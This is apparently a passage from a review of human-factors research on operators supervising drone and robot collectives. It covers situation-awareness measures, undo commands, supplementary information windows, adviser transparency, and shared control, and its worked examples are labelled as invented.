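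SART mixes awareness with workload. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) uses it alongside NASA-TLX to study people supervising ground and aerial vehicles. Moens and colleagues cite research in which SART and NASA-TLX scores were correlated, so the two may overlap. They also report that self-ratings of awareness tend to follow confidence and may rise after a success.

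The tablet study by Wattearachchi and colleagues used both SAGAT and SART. Its 31 participants each did six five-minute tasks, answering 14 questions at each of two freezes per task. In the second round of tasks, participants with better SAGAT scores brought the robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 with distance), while SART scores had no significant correlation with distance. The paper describes SAGAT and SART scores as rising together but reports a correlation of −0.51 between them. Either the sign or the interpretation must be wrong, because a negative correlation would mean that people who knew more rated their awareness lower.

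Checking whether operators step in when the group goes wrong and leave it alone otherwise is more useful than collecting trust ratings. An operator who trusts a collective heading for a poor site will probably let it carry on, so high trust is not good in itself.

### Task success and traces of use

Task success is the ultimate goal, but a group can succeed without its operator, as the consensus model often did. Researchers can therefore use success rates to measure the operator's contribution only by comparing them with runs that had no operator.

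The choice of score also affects whether operators appear to do worse on hard decisions. With the individual-robot display and the consensus model, the collectives moved to the best site in 81% of easy decisions and 66% of hard ones, but the average value of the chosen sites was about 90 out of 100 in both cases.

Task success is also a poor measure of awareness. In one of Wattearachchi and colleagues' tasks with moving hazards, the robots' median distance from the target rose from 2.4 metres on the first attempt to 9.5 metres on the second, while SAGAT awareness scores did not change significantly. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency and treated awareness, workload and performance separately, partly because information that improves awareness may also take effort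 to process.

Researchers can log operators' clicks and which windows they have open without interrupting them, but the logs don't show the reasons for this behavior. Operators may open a window often because its information is useful or because the main display lacks something they need constantly. They may also leave it open because they forgot to close it.

In the drone task, clicks were an unreliable sign of understanding. With the individual-robot display and the consensus model, operators who right-clicked more sites just before a question gave better answers about what the situation meant (a correlation of 0.37). With the abstract display and the baseline model, more right clicks went with slightly worse answers about basic facts (a correlation of −0.24).

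A researcher could learn more by removing the window for some operators and moving its figures to the main display for others. If operators make worse decisions without the figures, they were useful. If operators make better decisions when the figures are always visible, the main display should have included them.

### Measuring corrections

Six measures would show more directly how well operators correct their influence:

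- wrong commands: those that lower the expected result compared with not sending them;
- share noticed: the proportion of wrong commands that the operator recognises as mistakes;
- time to reversal: the time between a wrong command and the operator's attempt to reverse it;
- share recovered: how much of the loss caused by the mistake the operator makes good;
- needless reversals: reversals of commands that were right;
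- repeated commands: those the operator sends again although the first one worked.

The following log is invented. One operator supervises several collectives using the commands from the drone task. The operator can cancel only abandon commands and can report a mistake with a separate button.

| Time | What the operator does | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1:10 | Abandons site 4 for collective I | Wrong |
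| 1:40 | Abandons site 4 again | Repeated |
| 2:05 | Cancels the ban on site 4 | Correct reversal |
| 3:30 | Abandons site 9 for collective II | Right |
| 4:00 | Cancels the ban on site 9 | Needless reversal |
| 5:20 | Abandons site 12 for collective III | Wrong, and the operator never notices |
| 6:30 | Sends ten drones of collective IV to site 7 | Wrong |
| 6:50 | Reports the last command as a mistake | Noticed, but the operator cannot cancel it |

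Besides two cancellations, the operator sent five commands, of which three were wrong and one was a repeat. The operator noticed two of the three mistakes and reversed one, after 55 seconds. One of the cancellations was unnecessary. On its own, an average time to reversal of 55 seconds would look misleadingly good because it leaves out the two mistakes the operator never reversed, so the researcher should also report the share of mistakes reversed, which here is one in three.

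To calculate the share recovered, the researcher needs three results for each mistake: *A* without the mistake, *B* with the mistake left alone, and *C* with whatever the operator did about it. Then

share recovered = (*C* − *B*) / (*A* − *B*).

The invented figures below give the value of the chosen site averaged over many simulated runs, because a single run could turn out well or badly by chance.

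| Collective | *A*: no mistake | *B*: left alone | *C*: operator's response | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 96 | 80 | 92 | 12 of 16 points |
| III | 94 | 84 | 84 | 0 of 10 points |
| IV | 95 | 91 | 91 | 0 of 4 points |

The operator recovered 12 of the 30 points lost, or 40%. Averaging the three percentages (75%, 0% and 0%) would give 25%, because it weights every mistake equally, regardless of how many points each one lost. Adding up the points before dividing is usually better, and it avoids absurd percentages when a mistake loses almost no points.

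### Feeling in control, predicting the group and improving the result

An operator can feel in control, predict the group's behavior accurately or improve the result without doing the other two. For instance, an operator may correctly predict that a collective will move to a poor site but have no command to stop it. Another may send a helpful command by luck.

*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) found that operators' confidence in their interventions did not always match the results. The 27 participants watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels and could redirect it once in each. Novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experts (6.8) and well above people with intermediate experience (4.2). But the robot did not explore significantly more after novices intervened than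 it did alone, while experts and the intermediate group improved on the robot's own result. Only 19 people gave confidence ratings, including seven novices and five experts, so the averages are rough.

A study of undo should therefore measure all three outcomes. A cancel button might make operators feel more in control without improving the result, and a forecast might improve their predictions without helping them choose better commands.

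### An experiment that would separate the two strategies

Researchers could compare four versions of the same interface to find out what undo and supplementary information each contribute: one with neither, one with undo only, one with the information only, and one with both. Operators in all four groups would keep the ordinary commands, so those without undo could still try to compensate for a mistake. The awareness questions should not favour the groups with pop-up windows.

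An experiment should plant errors at known times, because operators make mistakes at different moments and some make hardly any. Jiang and colleagues offer a useful model. Until they intervened, all participants saw the same recording of a robot, which ran into trouble at set points. The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each intervention and compared the area explored with the area the robot explored alone.

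With a collective, the software could occasionally change an operator's command before it reaches the drones, so that "abandon site 4" becomes "abandon site 14", and show the changed command in the log. This would imitate a slip of the mouse. To imitate a misjudgement, the researcher could give the operator a wrong site value and correct it after the operator has acted on it. Both types of error are worth testing, since people may find it harder to spot a mistake they had a reason to make. Some trials should contain no planted error, so that researchers can measure how often operators reverse good commands.

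For each trial, the researcher would also run two simulations of the collective. One would leave out the operator, to show whether the person helped. The other would keep the operator's commands but leave out the planted error, to show how much the error reduced performance. The table gives invented results for the share of this loss that operators recover.

| | Basic display | With supplementary information |
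|---|---|---|
| No undo | 20% | 35% |
| Undo | 30% | 70% |

Undo adds 10 percentage points with the basic display and 35 with the extra information. The 25-point difference is the interaction between the two strategies. A positive interaction like this would mean that each strategy helps more when the other is present, as expected if they depend on each other.

If operators with both undo and the information recovered 45%, there would be no interaction, and a designer could add up the separate benefits. If they recovered only 35%, undo would add nothing once operators had the information, perhaps because they could then repair the damage just as well with ordinary commands.

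When a study has four equal groups of different people, the margin of error for an interaction is twice that for the average effect of undo, so the study needs about four times as many people to detect an interaction of the same size.

### Expertise and changing swarm size

The four groups also need a similar mix of experience. In Jiang and colleagues' study, novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, while experts gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. A group with more novices might therefore correct errors sooner without recovering more. The analysis also appears to count each person's four interventions as if they came from different people, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

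In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its main mistake there came near the end, and many participants had probably used their only intervention by then. An experiment on undo should therefore allow several corrections per trial and vary when the errors occur.

The number of robots also matters, including how many the operator was watching just before. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the number changed by two or four drones, accuracy showed no clear pattern. But participants tended to rate the same number of drones as harder work if they had just watched a larger swarm, and as easier or no different if they had just watched a smaller one.

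When the number changed by eight or more, this effect on workload disappeared, and accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change resets the operator's sense of workload. This explanation is tentative because they had predicted in their preprint that larger changes would shift workload more. They also report patterns in the averages without significance tests, and participants watched the drones without sending any commands.

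Still, the results suggest that two interfaces could receive different workload ratings just because one came after a trial with more robots. The simplest precaution is to use the same number of robots throughout. If the number has to vary, researchers can order the trials so that each change in swarm size occurs equally often, as the paper's first study did with its clips.

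## What the experiments with robot collectives found

The main evidence on people supervising drone collectives comes from 56 participants. Half used the abstract display, which originated in a Vanderbilt University doctoral thesis, *Discrete Consensus Decisions in Human-Collective Teams* (Cody, 2018). The other half used the individual-robot display at Oregon State University.

Three papers from 2020 analyse these people's trials. Cody and colleagues compared decision models using data from the abstract-display group. In March, Roundtree and colleagues compared the two displays under the consensus model, and in September they added the baseline model. The September analysis appeared in the journal *ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction* in 2022. The three papers largely share the same data, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

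### Two groups at two universities

The study had 28 participants at Vanderbilt and 33 at Oregon State, but the researchers excluded five from Oregon State, four because of software failures and one because the procedure had varied. Most participants were between 18 and 30. They practised with each decision model before supervising four collectives for about 20 minutes, in two parts, one starting with easy decisions and the other with hard ones. The analysis covers each person's first 12 decisions with each model, or 336 decisions per model for each group of participants.

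Participants were not randomly assigned to a display, and the groups differed in other ways. The abstract-display group used the consensus model and the older model it was built on, in either order, and then the baseline model. The individual-robot group used only the consensus model and then the baseline model. Half of the abstract-display group therefore had an extra 20 minutes of practice with the interface before using the consensus model, and all of them had it before using the baseline model.

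The screens also differed, and the awareness probes may have too. Cody and colleagues list four questions about perception and five about comprehension, while Roundtree and colleagues list five about perception and four about comprehension. Participants' backgrounds are a less likely explanation for the results. The individual-robot group scored slightly higher on a test of spatial reasoning (12.4 against 10.9 out of 24) and rated their video-game skills higher (4.6 against 3.6 out of 7). Neither difference was significant, and both should have helped that group, which did worse.

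The simulation was also easier than a real mission. Cody and colleagues assumed that the drones flew at a constant 60 kilometres per hour for at least an hour, although many commercial models can fly for only about 25 minutes. The drones also exchanged messages over 30 metres, which is difficult between fast-moving aircraft. Roundtree and colleagues say that the effects of limited bandwidth, delay and inaccurate information still need study. All three would make it harder to correct a command in time, and could leave a pop-up window showing old figures.

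### The two displays under the consensus model

Operators with the abstract display did better on all the main measures. They answered 90% of the probes correctly, compared with 65% for the individual-robot group, and the gap was significant for perception, comprehension and projection. A slightly different mix of questions could not produce a gap that large at all three levels.

They also chose the best site more often and a little faster. The table compares both groups with simulations in which the collectives ran without an operator.

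| | Individual-robot display | Same task, no operator | Abstract display | Same task, no operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen | 75% | 74% | 88% | 75% |
| Easy decisions | 81% | 77% | 94% | 77% |
| Hard decisions | 66% | 62% | 81% | 64% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The simulations gave nearly the same results for both groups, so easier maps for the abstract-display group do not explain the difference. It must come from the operators, the displays or the way the researchers ran the two experiments.

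With the individual-robot display, operators improved decisions only slightly. Their success rate was about 4 percentage points higher than the simulation's for both easy and hard decisions, but only 1 point higher overall, apparently because a larger share of the simulated decisions were easy. Roundtree and colleagues report the overall gain as highly significant, but their test seems unsuitable. Each operator decision scored either 0 or 100, while the simulated scores appear to be averages over ten runs, with a median of 70. Three quarters of the operator decisions scored 100 and so ranked above most of the simulated averages. The test would therefore have shown a difference even if the two success rates had been identical. A gain of 4 points in 336 decisions could easily be due to chance.

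The gain with the abstract display was about 17 points in both easy and hard decisions, too large to dismiss in this way. Operators also saved about half a minute per decision with the individual-robot display and 50 seconds with the abstract one. They could do this by sending extra supporters to a promising site, or by using the decide command once a site had 30% support instead of waiting for 50%.

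An operator can contribute more when the collective does badly alone. Without an operator, collectives using the older model chose the best site in only 7% of hard decisions. Cody and colleagues write that teams using the consensus model were 25% more accurate in hard decisions than teams using the older one. If they mean percentage points, as they do when comparing the simulations, teams using the older model chose the best site in about 56% of them. Operators would then have added nearly 50 points to the older model's accuracy, almost three times what they added to the consensus model's with the same display.

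The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the abstract display's advantage because they treat all 672 decisions as independent, although each person made 12 of them and some people are better at the task. The 13-point gap in success is probably large enough to survive a correction for this, but the 21-second gap in decision time (p = 0.03) might not be. The correction would not remove the effects of extra practice or a different laboratory.

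Participants' ratings mostly agree with the objective results. The abstract-display group rated their understanding of the collectives at 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the individual-robot group, and scored higher on the situation-awareness questionnaire. Overall workload did not differ significantly, but mental demand was higher with the abstract display. Roundtree and colleagues report better self-rated performance with the individual-robot display, based on that group's higher score on the performance part of the workload questionnaire (10.7 against 5.1). On the standard form, however, a high score on that part means people felt less successful, which would fit the other results better.

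In March 2020, Roundtree and colleagues concluded that the abstract display was more transparent, partly because it seemed to depend less on the operator's abilities. With the individual-robot display, people with better spatial reasoning answered slightly more questions correctly (a correlation of 0.17), while the abstract display showed no such link. But the median score with the abstract display was 100% at each level of question, which left the test little room to reveal differences in ability.

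### When the operator has to make the decision

Roundtree and colleagues write that the operator's greater involvement under the baseline model led to better performance. Their figures support this claim for only one of the displays.

| | Individual-robot, consensus | Individual-robot, baseline | Abstract, consensus | Abstract, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen | 75% | 75% | 88% | 93% |
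| Easy decisions | 81% | 85% | 94% | 96% |
| Hard decisions | 66% | 61% | 81% | 88% |
| Minutes per decision | 4.3 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Investigate commands per decision | 2.1 | 8.7 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| Perception probes correct | 59% | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Comprehension probes correct | 72% | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Projection probes correct | 65% | 52% | 90% | 77% |

The extra work slowed decisions by about 80 seconds with either display. An operator had to gather at least 60 supporters, ten at a time, while three other collectives needed attention. For each command, the operator had to choose its type, the collective and the site, and then confirm. To repeat a command, the operator had to select the site again.

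Some of that time may have been useful. Among hard decisions under the baseline model, slower ones were right somewhat more often (correlations of 0.32 and 0.25 for the two displays). The best site was far from the hub in these decisions, so an operator who waited gave the drones time to find and assess it. Among easy decisions under the consensus model, slower ones were right less often with the individual-robot display (a correlation of −0.42). The best site was close to the hub in these decisions, so a long decision probably meant that something had gone wrong.

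Involvement may also help because an operator can send drones to the most valuable site on the map, however far away it is. This only works if the operator can identify that site and track its support, which the abstract-display group apparently could. The individual-robot group sent almost twice as many investigate commands per decision, enough to move 87 drones, but did no better than under the consensus model.

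Practice may also explain the rise from 88% to 93%. All participants used the baseline model last, and Cody and colleagues expected it to benefit from what people had already learned. But the individual-robot group had also practised, and their success rate did not rise.

With the individual-robot display, operators' perception was significantly better under the baseline model than under the consensus model, probably because people who have to direct the drones pay attention to where they are going. Projection was worse under the baseline model with both displays, significantly so with the abstract one. Under the consensus model, a site in the lead tends to attract more drones, so its future is fairly easy to predict. Under the baseline model, its future depends largely on what the operator does next, which the operator may not have decided when asked.

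Roundtree and colleagues' results conflict on which model participants thought they understood better. In the table of rankings, both groups put the baseline model first for understanding, but the accompanying text reports the reverse. Ratings given straight after each trial support the table. The individual-robot group rated their understanding at 5.9 out of 7 under the baseline model and 4.9 under the consensus model.

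Roundtree and colleagues credit operator involvement with better results, but they recommend algorithms that can complete the task without an operator. A collective that depends on its operator stops making decisions when the link fails or the operator is busy, and even with a perfect link it took over a minute longer.

### How often operators abandoned the best site

The advice to provide undo is based mainly on one finding. Under the consensus model, the "highest value target abandoned" figure was 32% with the individual-robot display and 44% with the abstract one. The papers describe this figure as a percentage of times per participant but don't give the denominator.

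The 44% figure for abandoning the best site cannot be a percentage of all decisions, because Roundtree and colleagues report only about one abandon command for every ten decisions with the abstract display.

The figure makes sense as a share of the sites that each person abandoned. A related measure supports this reading. Roundtree and colleagues also measured how often a site's window was open when operators abandoned it, but their comparison included only 49 of the 56 participants under the baseline model, presumably because the other seven never abandoned a site and so had no percentage.

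Operators rarely rejected a site, but when they did, it was often the best one. So they rejected the best site in fewer than a third of their decisions.

It is uncertain how rare abandon commands were, because two of the paper's counts conflict. The rate of about 0.1 commands per decision comes to 34 abandon commands for the individual-robot group and 30 for the abstract-display group. But the paper also reports averages of 1.5 and 2.2 "interventions" per person, or 42 and 62 per group. Interventions are abandon commands for sites that already had at least 10% support, so there cannot be more of them than there are abandon commands in total. The researchers could not match interventions to particular decisions, so the lower counts may leave out those that were unmatched.

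The percentages are based on very few commands per person. At least half of the individual-robot group intervened at most once under the consensus model. Someone who abandoned a single site could score only 0% or 100%, and counted as much in the average as someone who abandoned seven. It is therefore unsurprising that scores in both groups ranged from 0% to 100% and that the difference between 32% and 44% was not significant.

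By a rough calculation, a better undo could have prevented at most a sixth of the failures to choose the best site with the individual-robot display. With the abstract display, the maximum is between a third and two thirds. Collectives missed the best site in 84 decisions with the individual-robot display and 39 with the abstract one. If the percentages apply to all the abandon commands in each group, operators abandoned the best site about 11 to 14 times and 13 to 27 times respectively. The calculation assumes that every one of these commands caused a failure and that undoing it would have prevented that failure.

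These are upper limits, because some of the commands were probably deliberate, to keep two collectives from moving to the same site. Others may have been reasonable when the operator sent them. The drones measured values with an error of 10%, about the same as the gap between one site's value and the next. Cody and colleagues also note that the values on the screen fluctuated early in a decision. An operator could therefore abandon a site that looked second-best but was the best.

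There is little direct evidence that abandoning sites harmed the results. With the individual-robot display, more abandon commands were weakly correlated with lower success in easy decisions under the consensus model (−0.19), but with higher success in hard decisions under the baseline model (0.20). There was no significant correlation under either model with the abstract display, where the share of best sites among those abandoned was highest.

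After using the consensus model, operators in the abstract-display group rated the effectiveness of the abandon command at 6.2 out of 7, higher than either of the other two commands. They may have been rating whether the collective obeyed the command rather than whether issuing it was a good idea. But an operator who sees a command work as intended has no obvious reason to use the cancel button.

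Roundtree and colleagues also suggest reasons for the abandoned sites that undo would not address. The abstract display used only half of a site's icon to show its value, so the best site may not have stood out. Operators may have been overloaded, or distracted by the probes. An operator who abandoned the best site for any of these reasons would have to notice the mistake before a cancel button could help, and every participant already had one. The recommendation to provide undo is a sensible inference from the abandoned sites, but the experiments did not take the button away to test it.

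### Open windows and correct answers

The first evidence for supplementary information is that the abstract-display group answered more probe questions correctly even though its screens were more cluttered, mainly with open pop-up windows. Within that group, under the baseline model, operators who had more on the screen 15 seconds before a projection question were also more likely to answer it correctly (a correlation of 0.45). The correlation was 0.20 for all questions together. Under the consensus model, clutter correlated with correct answers only for perception questions, at 0.16. The individual-robot group showed no such correlation under either model.

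The choice of questions could explain much of this, since 16 of the 24 depended on the windows, 13 of them on the windows for sites. One question asked which collective had reached majority support for site 7. An operator with that site's window open could read off the answer, while one who understood the general situation well but had no window open had to look for it. Roundtree and colleagues suggest spreading the questions more evenly over the icons, messages and command log. Separate results for the eight questions that did not need the windows would show whether the abstract-display group understood more or just had the answers on screen, but they do not give these results.

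The individual-robot group could also watch the streams of drones, but these show only roughly how much support a site has, and answering a question about a majority requires a number.

A better test of the windows is whether they helped operators choose well. With the abstract display and the consensus model, operators succeeded slightly more often when the window for the chosen site had been open longer. The correlation was 0.11 overall and 0.16 in hard decisions, so window time accounts for about 1% and 3% of the variation in success. The windows may not have caused even this small difference, because operators who had already spotted the best site had good reason to keep its window open while support grew.

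In their March paper, Roundtree and colleagues recommend pop-up windows, which operators used heavily, but they also write that relying on them "is not ideal" and that the icons should show more of what operators were looking up. These views are compatible if operators needed the figures and used the windows only because the designers had put the figures there. But as with undo, the researchers never removed the windows, or moved their figures to the icons, to see how operators' choices changed.

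## How much added information helps operators

Every operator in the drone experiments saw the same pop-up windows, but other researchers have varied how much information people receive. Most of them used an automated adviser, a program that recommends a plan for a person to accept or reject. The researchers know which recommendations are wrong, so they can easily count how often people catch the wrong ones.

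### Early experiments with advisers

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had participants send a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, a software agent offered a preferred plan and a backup. The preferred plan was wrong on three missions out of eight because of outside information, such as what the commander wanted. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of information:

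- the plan alone;
- the plan and the reasons for it, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage;
- the plan, the reasons and what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

Bhaskara (2017) reports in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* that participants did better with more information, and that neither their workload nor their response time increased. Most of the improvement came from showing the reasons for a plan. Participants accepted correct plans 87% of the time when they saw the reasons, an increase of 11% over seeing the plan alone. Adding the uncertainties raised this to only 89%.

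Bhaskara reviewed five early studies, including this one, and found that reasons generally helped but that adding more information sometimes worsened performance. In one study, an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route, and the highest level of information included the age of the report behind each recommendation. The researchers thought this created ambiguity, presumably because participants had to decide whether an hour-old report of fog still mattered. In another study, people monitored a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Their situation awareness improved when the display showed the robot's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed uncertainty.

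### Seventeen experiments compared

By early 2021, van de Merwe and colleagues could find 17 suitable experiments, the oldest from 2014. The experiments' results depended partly on the operator's task.

| Operator's task | Studies | Effect of more information |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject proposals | 6 | Usually more accurate decisions, no change in workload, mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better performance, with awareness better or unchanged and workload often lower |
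| Only watch | 6 | No consistent effect |

Nine of the studies measured situation awareness, which improved in some and stayed the same in the rest. The kind of information probably matters. Operators in a simulated nuclear control room rated their awareness higher when messages explained why equipment had failed, not just which equipment it was. In another study, a robot announced that it saw an obstacle and was turning. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision, which most people could have guessed, made no difference.

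Only two of the 17 studies found an increase in workload. In one, participants looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they reported more physical demand, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading.

Supervising a collective most resembles the tasks in which operators had to step in, and one result from those tasks is a reason for caution about pop-up windows. In two of the nuclear experiments, licensed operators received extra information about individual components, some of it next to the equipment on the screen. They responded faster and reported less workload. In a third experiment, an agent ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Operators with these displays noticed fewer problems and checked the system less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the displays drew attention away from the plant, and that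 watching both was too much. But the automation had also changed, so the separate displays may not be the cause.

The evidence has other limits. Participants were not experts in 12 of the 17 studies, sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176 people, and only five studies measured awareness, workload and performance together.

### When operators choose what to see

Designers who put information in pop-up windows rely on operators to know when they need it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people benefit from choosing how much information they see.

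Participants picked one of two unmanned vehicles for each mission. The vehicles had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot them, and each mission gave these scores different weights. Symbols on the map marked conditions, such as rain, that changed the scores. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right on 80% of missions.

With little information, participants saw only how the Recommender weighed the three scores. With more, they also saw bar charts showing its calculations and which vehicle it rated better on each score. If the Recommender had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from its chart, so participants could catch the mistake by comparing the chart with the map.

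In the first experiment, 73 students completed 50 missions with little information and 50 with more, in random order. On 50 other missions, they chose the amount after a six-second preview that left out the advice. In the second experiment, 88 students completed 50 missions under each condition, without the preview. When they had a choice, they started with little information and could click for more at any time.

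Participants asked for more information on only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although it appeared immediately and hardly cluttered the screen. In the second experiment, 21 people never asked for it and 12 always did. In the first, participants rated the missions where they asked for more information as harder than the rest (5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9), but they asked only slightly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40%, compared with 37%).

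Letting people choose how much information to see did not make their decisions more accurate than giving them either fixed amount. This result is hard to interpret in the first experiment, because people who always got more information were no better at telling right advice from wrong either, so extra information had little benefit that choice could increase. The second experiment is a better test because, by the last block of missions, people with the fuller display were better at telling right advice from wrong than people with the basic one. People who could choose did not differ significantly from either group, but with about 29 people in each group, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

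Letting people choose when to see more information may not help, partly because they ask for it when the task looks hard, which isn't necessarily when the adviser is wrong. The Recommender could fail to account for the rain on a mission that looked easy. Operators in the drone task may have had a similar problem, since they had little reason to open a window and check a command if they didn't suspect it was a mistake.

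In an earlier study that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, participants asked for more information on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the information in a fixed order, and were about as accurate. This is evidence against forcing people to read everything, but it doesn't show that a window is better than a permanent display.

In Tatasciore and colleagues' task, the map and the weights contained everything needed to find the right answer, and the extra information only showed how the Recommender had reached its answer. People may skip such explanations but still open a window for a figure they cannot get elsewhere, such as how many drones support a site.

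### Agreeing too readily with the machine

More explanation can make people more inclined to agree with a machine, even when it is wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments that their group had run with almost the same task. With more information, participants accepted correct advice more often but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Their overall accuracy still rose, and they decided faster.

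To see how both can happen, let *H* be the share of correct advice that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. Researchers calculate two numbers from them:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0. A higher *d*′ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A more negative *c* means the person is more inclined to agree, whatever the advice. The table shows invented results for 100 missions with an adviser that is right on 80.

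| | Little information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 70 of 80 | 75 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 83 | 87 |
| *d*′ | 1.54 | 1.79 |
| *c* | −0.38 | −0.64 |

With the extra information, the person rejects five fewer good plans but accepts one more bad plan, a net gain of four right decisions. The information does harm overall if following a bad plan is more than five times as harmful as rejecting a good one. If the adviser were right only half the time and *H* and *F* stayed the same, the gain would be less than one right decision per 100 missions.

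People adjust to an adviser's reliability. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people 120 missions each, with an adviser that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. One display showed only the adviser's final scores, and a fuller one also showed how it had calculated them. With the simpler display, people used correct advice less accurately when the adviser was less reliable, but this difference was not significant with the fuller display. Decisions took 13.5 seconds with the fuller display and 18.0 with the simpler one.

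Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the explanation kept people from rejecting good advice just because the adviser was often wrong. But they counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant also judged correctly whether the adviser's information was accurate. The fuller display made errors in that information easier to see, so some of the improvement may have come from participants spotting more errors rather than accepting more good plans.

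The fuller display did not help people catch the reliable adviser's rare mistakes. They rejected 65% of its wrong plans, about the same as with the simpler display (67%). People who used the fuller display with the unreliable adviser rejected 76% of its wrong plans. People probably check less when the adviser is usually right, so they get little use out of a detailed explanation.

One possible remedy is to tell people when to be suspicious. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 people worked with an adviser that was right 75% of the time. About half of them also saw labels describing the adviser as "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. Showing the adviser's calculations again improved accuracy and increased the tendency to agree, but the confidence labels brought no overall benefit. When the adviser was labelled "somewhat" confident,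 people rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice. The label changed how inclined they were to agree (*c*) without making them significantly better at telling good advice from bad (*d*′).

### A message that prevents needless commands

Information can also stop an operator from interfering with a machine that is working properly, so that there is nothing to undo. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) studied this with 24 people who each monitored fleets of three, five, seven and nine automated vehicles for 15 minutes at a time. Participants watched recorded videos of the vehicles, which stopped now and then, and decided whether to call in a remote driver. Each video came with a message giving the reason for the stop, a timer and a coloured border. The border normally turned amber after a vehicle had stood still for ten seconds, to show that the stop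 was expected to be temporary.

Once in each 15-minute session, one vehicle made a long stop without the amber alert appearing on its border. Participants intervened more often in these cases, whether the stop was harmless or meant to prompt an intervention. Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more problems without the alert. In their view, the alert prevented some unnecessary interventions but also some that might have been needed.

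They suggest that an unexplained stop creates tension, that people tend to prefer acting to waiting, and that the alert reassured participants that the vehicle was aware of its situation. Another explanation is that participants had learned to expect the amber border and took its absence as a sign of a fault. The experiment compared a working alert with one that failed to appear, so it does not show how people would behave with an interface that never had one. The alert also failed only at a vehicle's last stop of the session, when participants may have behaved differently anyway.

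The messages seem to have mattered more than the colour. Participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Over half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and the display gave no progress updates. One participant described starting to doubt, as time went on, whether such a stop was deliberate.

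Operators in the drone task who are tempted to repeat an abandon command might also wait if they saw a message such as "command received, 12 supporters still to return". Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when a vehicle is working as expected and no message when it is uncertain. That would be risky with a collective, because silence could also mean that the link has failed.

### When several operators share the robots

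When two people command the same group of robots, each must also distinguish the other's influence from what the robots do on their own. In *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021), 18 students worked in pairs with nine real robots to move six objects to a goal area within eight minutes. If both operators commanded the same robot, it followed the later command, so one could accidentally override the other.

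The students viewed the robots through tablets that drew information over the camera picture. Each pair played one game in each of four modes.

| Mode | What the tablet showed |
|---|---|
| None | The controls, with no feedback |
| Central | Each robot's heading and task, and the other operator's commands, drawn on the robots and objects in view |
| Peripheral | Icons for all robots and objects at the edge of the screen, locks for reserving an object, and a log of the other operator's last three actions |
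| Mixed | Everything from the central and peripheral modes |

Participants reported understanding their partner's intentions and actions best in the mixed mode and worst with no feedback. The published ranking scores imply that all 18 participants preferred the mixed mode. Of the two partial modes, the central one gave a clearer idea of what the robots were doing, while the peripheral one gave a better idea of what the partner intended. But the number of points scored did not differ significantly between the modes. The experiment could have missed a real effect, because it had only nine pairs and they improved from game to game.

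*On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* repeated the comparison with 14 people who controlled simulated robots through a web browser. Ratings of awareness and trust were again mostly highest in the mixed mode, but points did not differ significantly. The paper also compared talking, sharing information through the display, doing both and doing neither, with another 14 people. Talking gave them a better idea of their partner's intentions, while the display was better for following the robots.

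These results suggest that operators who share robots should be able to talk before reversing each other's commands. A log can show that a colleague sent a robot away, but not that the colleague did it to clear a path.

### From one adviser to a large group

The adviser experiments worked partly because people could check the explanation against the map. A collective has no equivalent of the Recommender's bar charts, because no drone calculates a plan for the whole group. A designer could assemble an explanation from the drones' reports, such as that a site is leading because it is close to the hub and gained supporters early. But that explanation could be wrong, and the operator would have few ways to check it.

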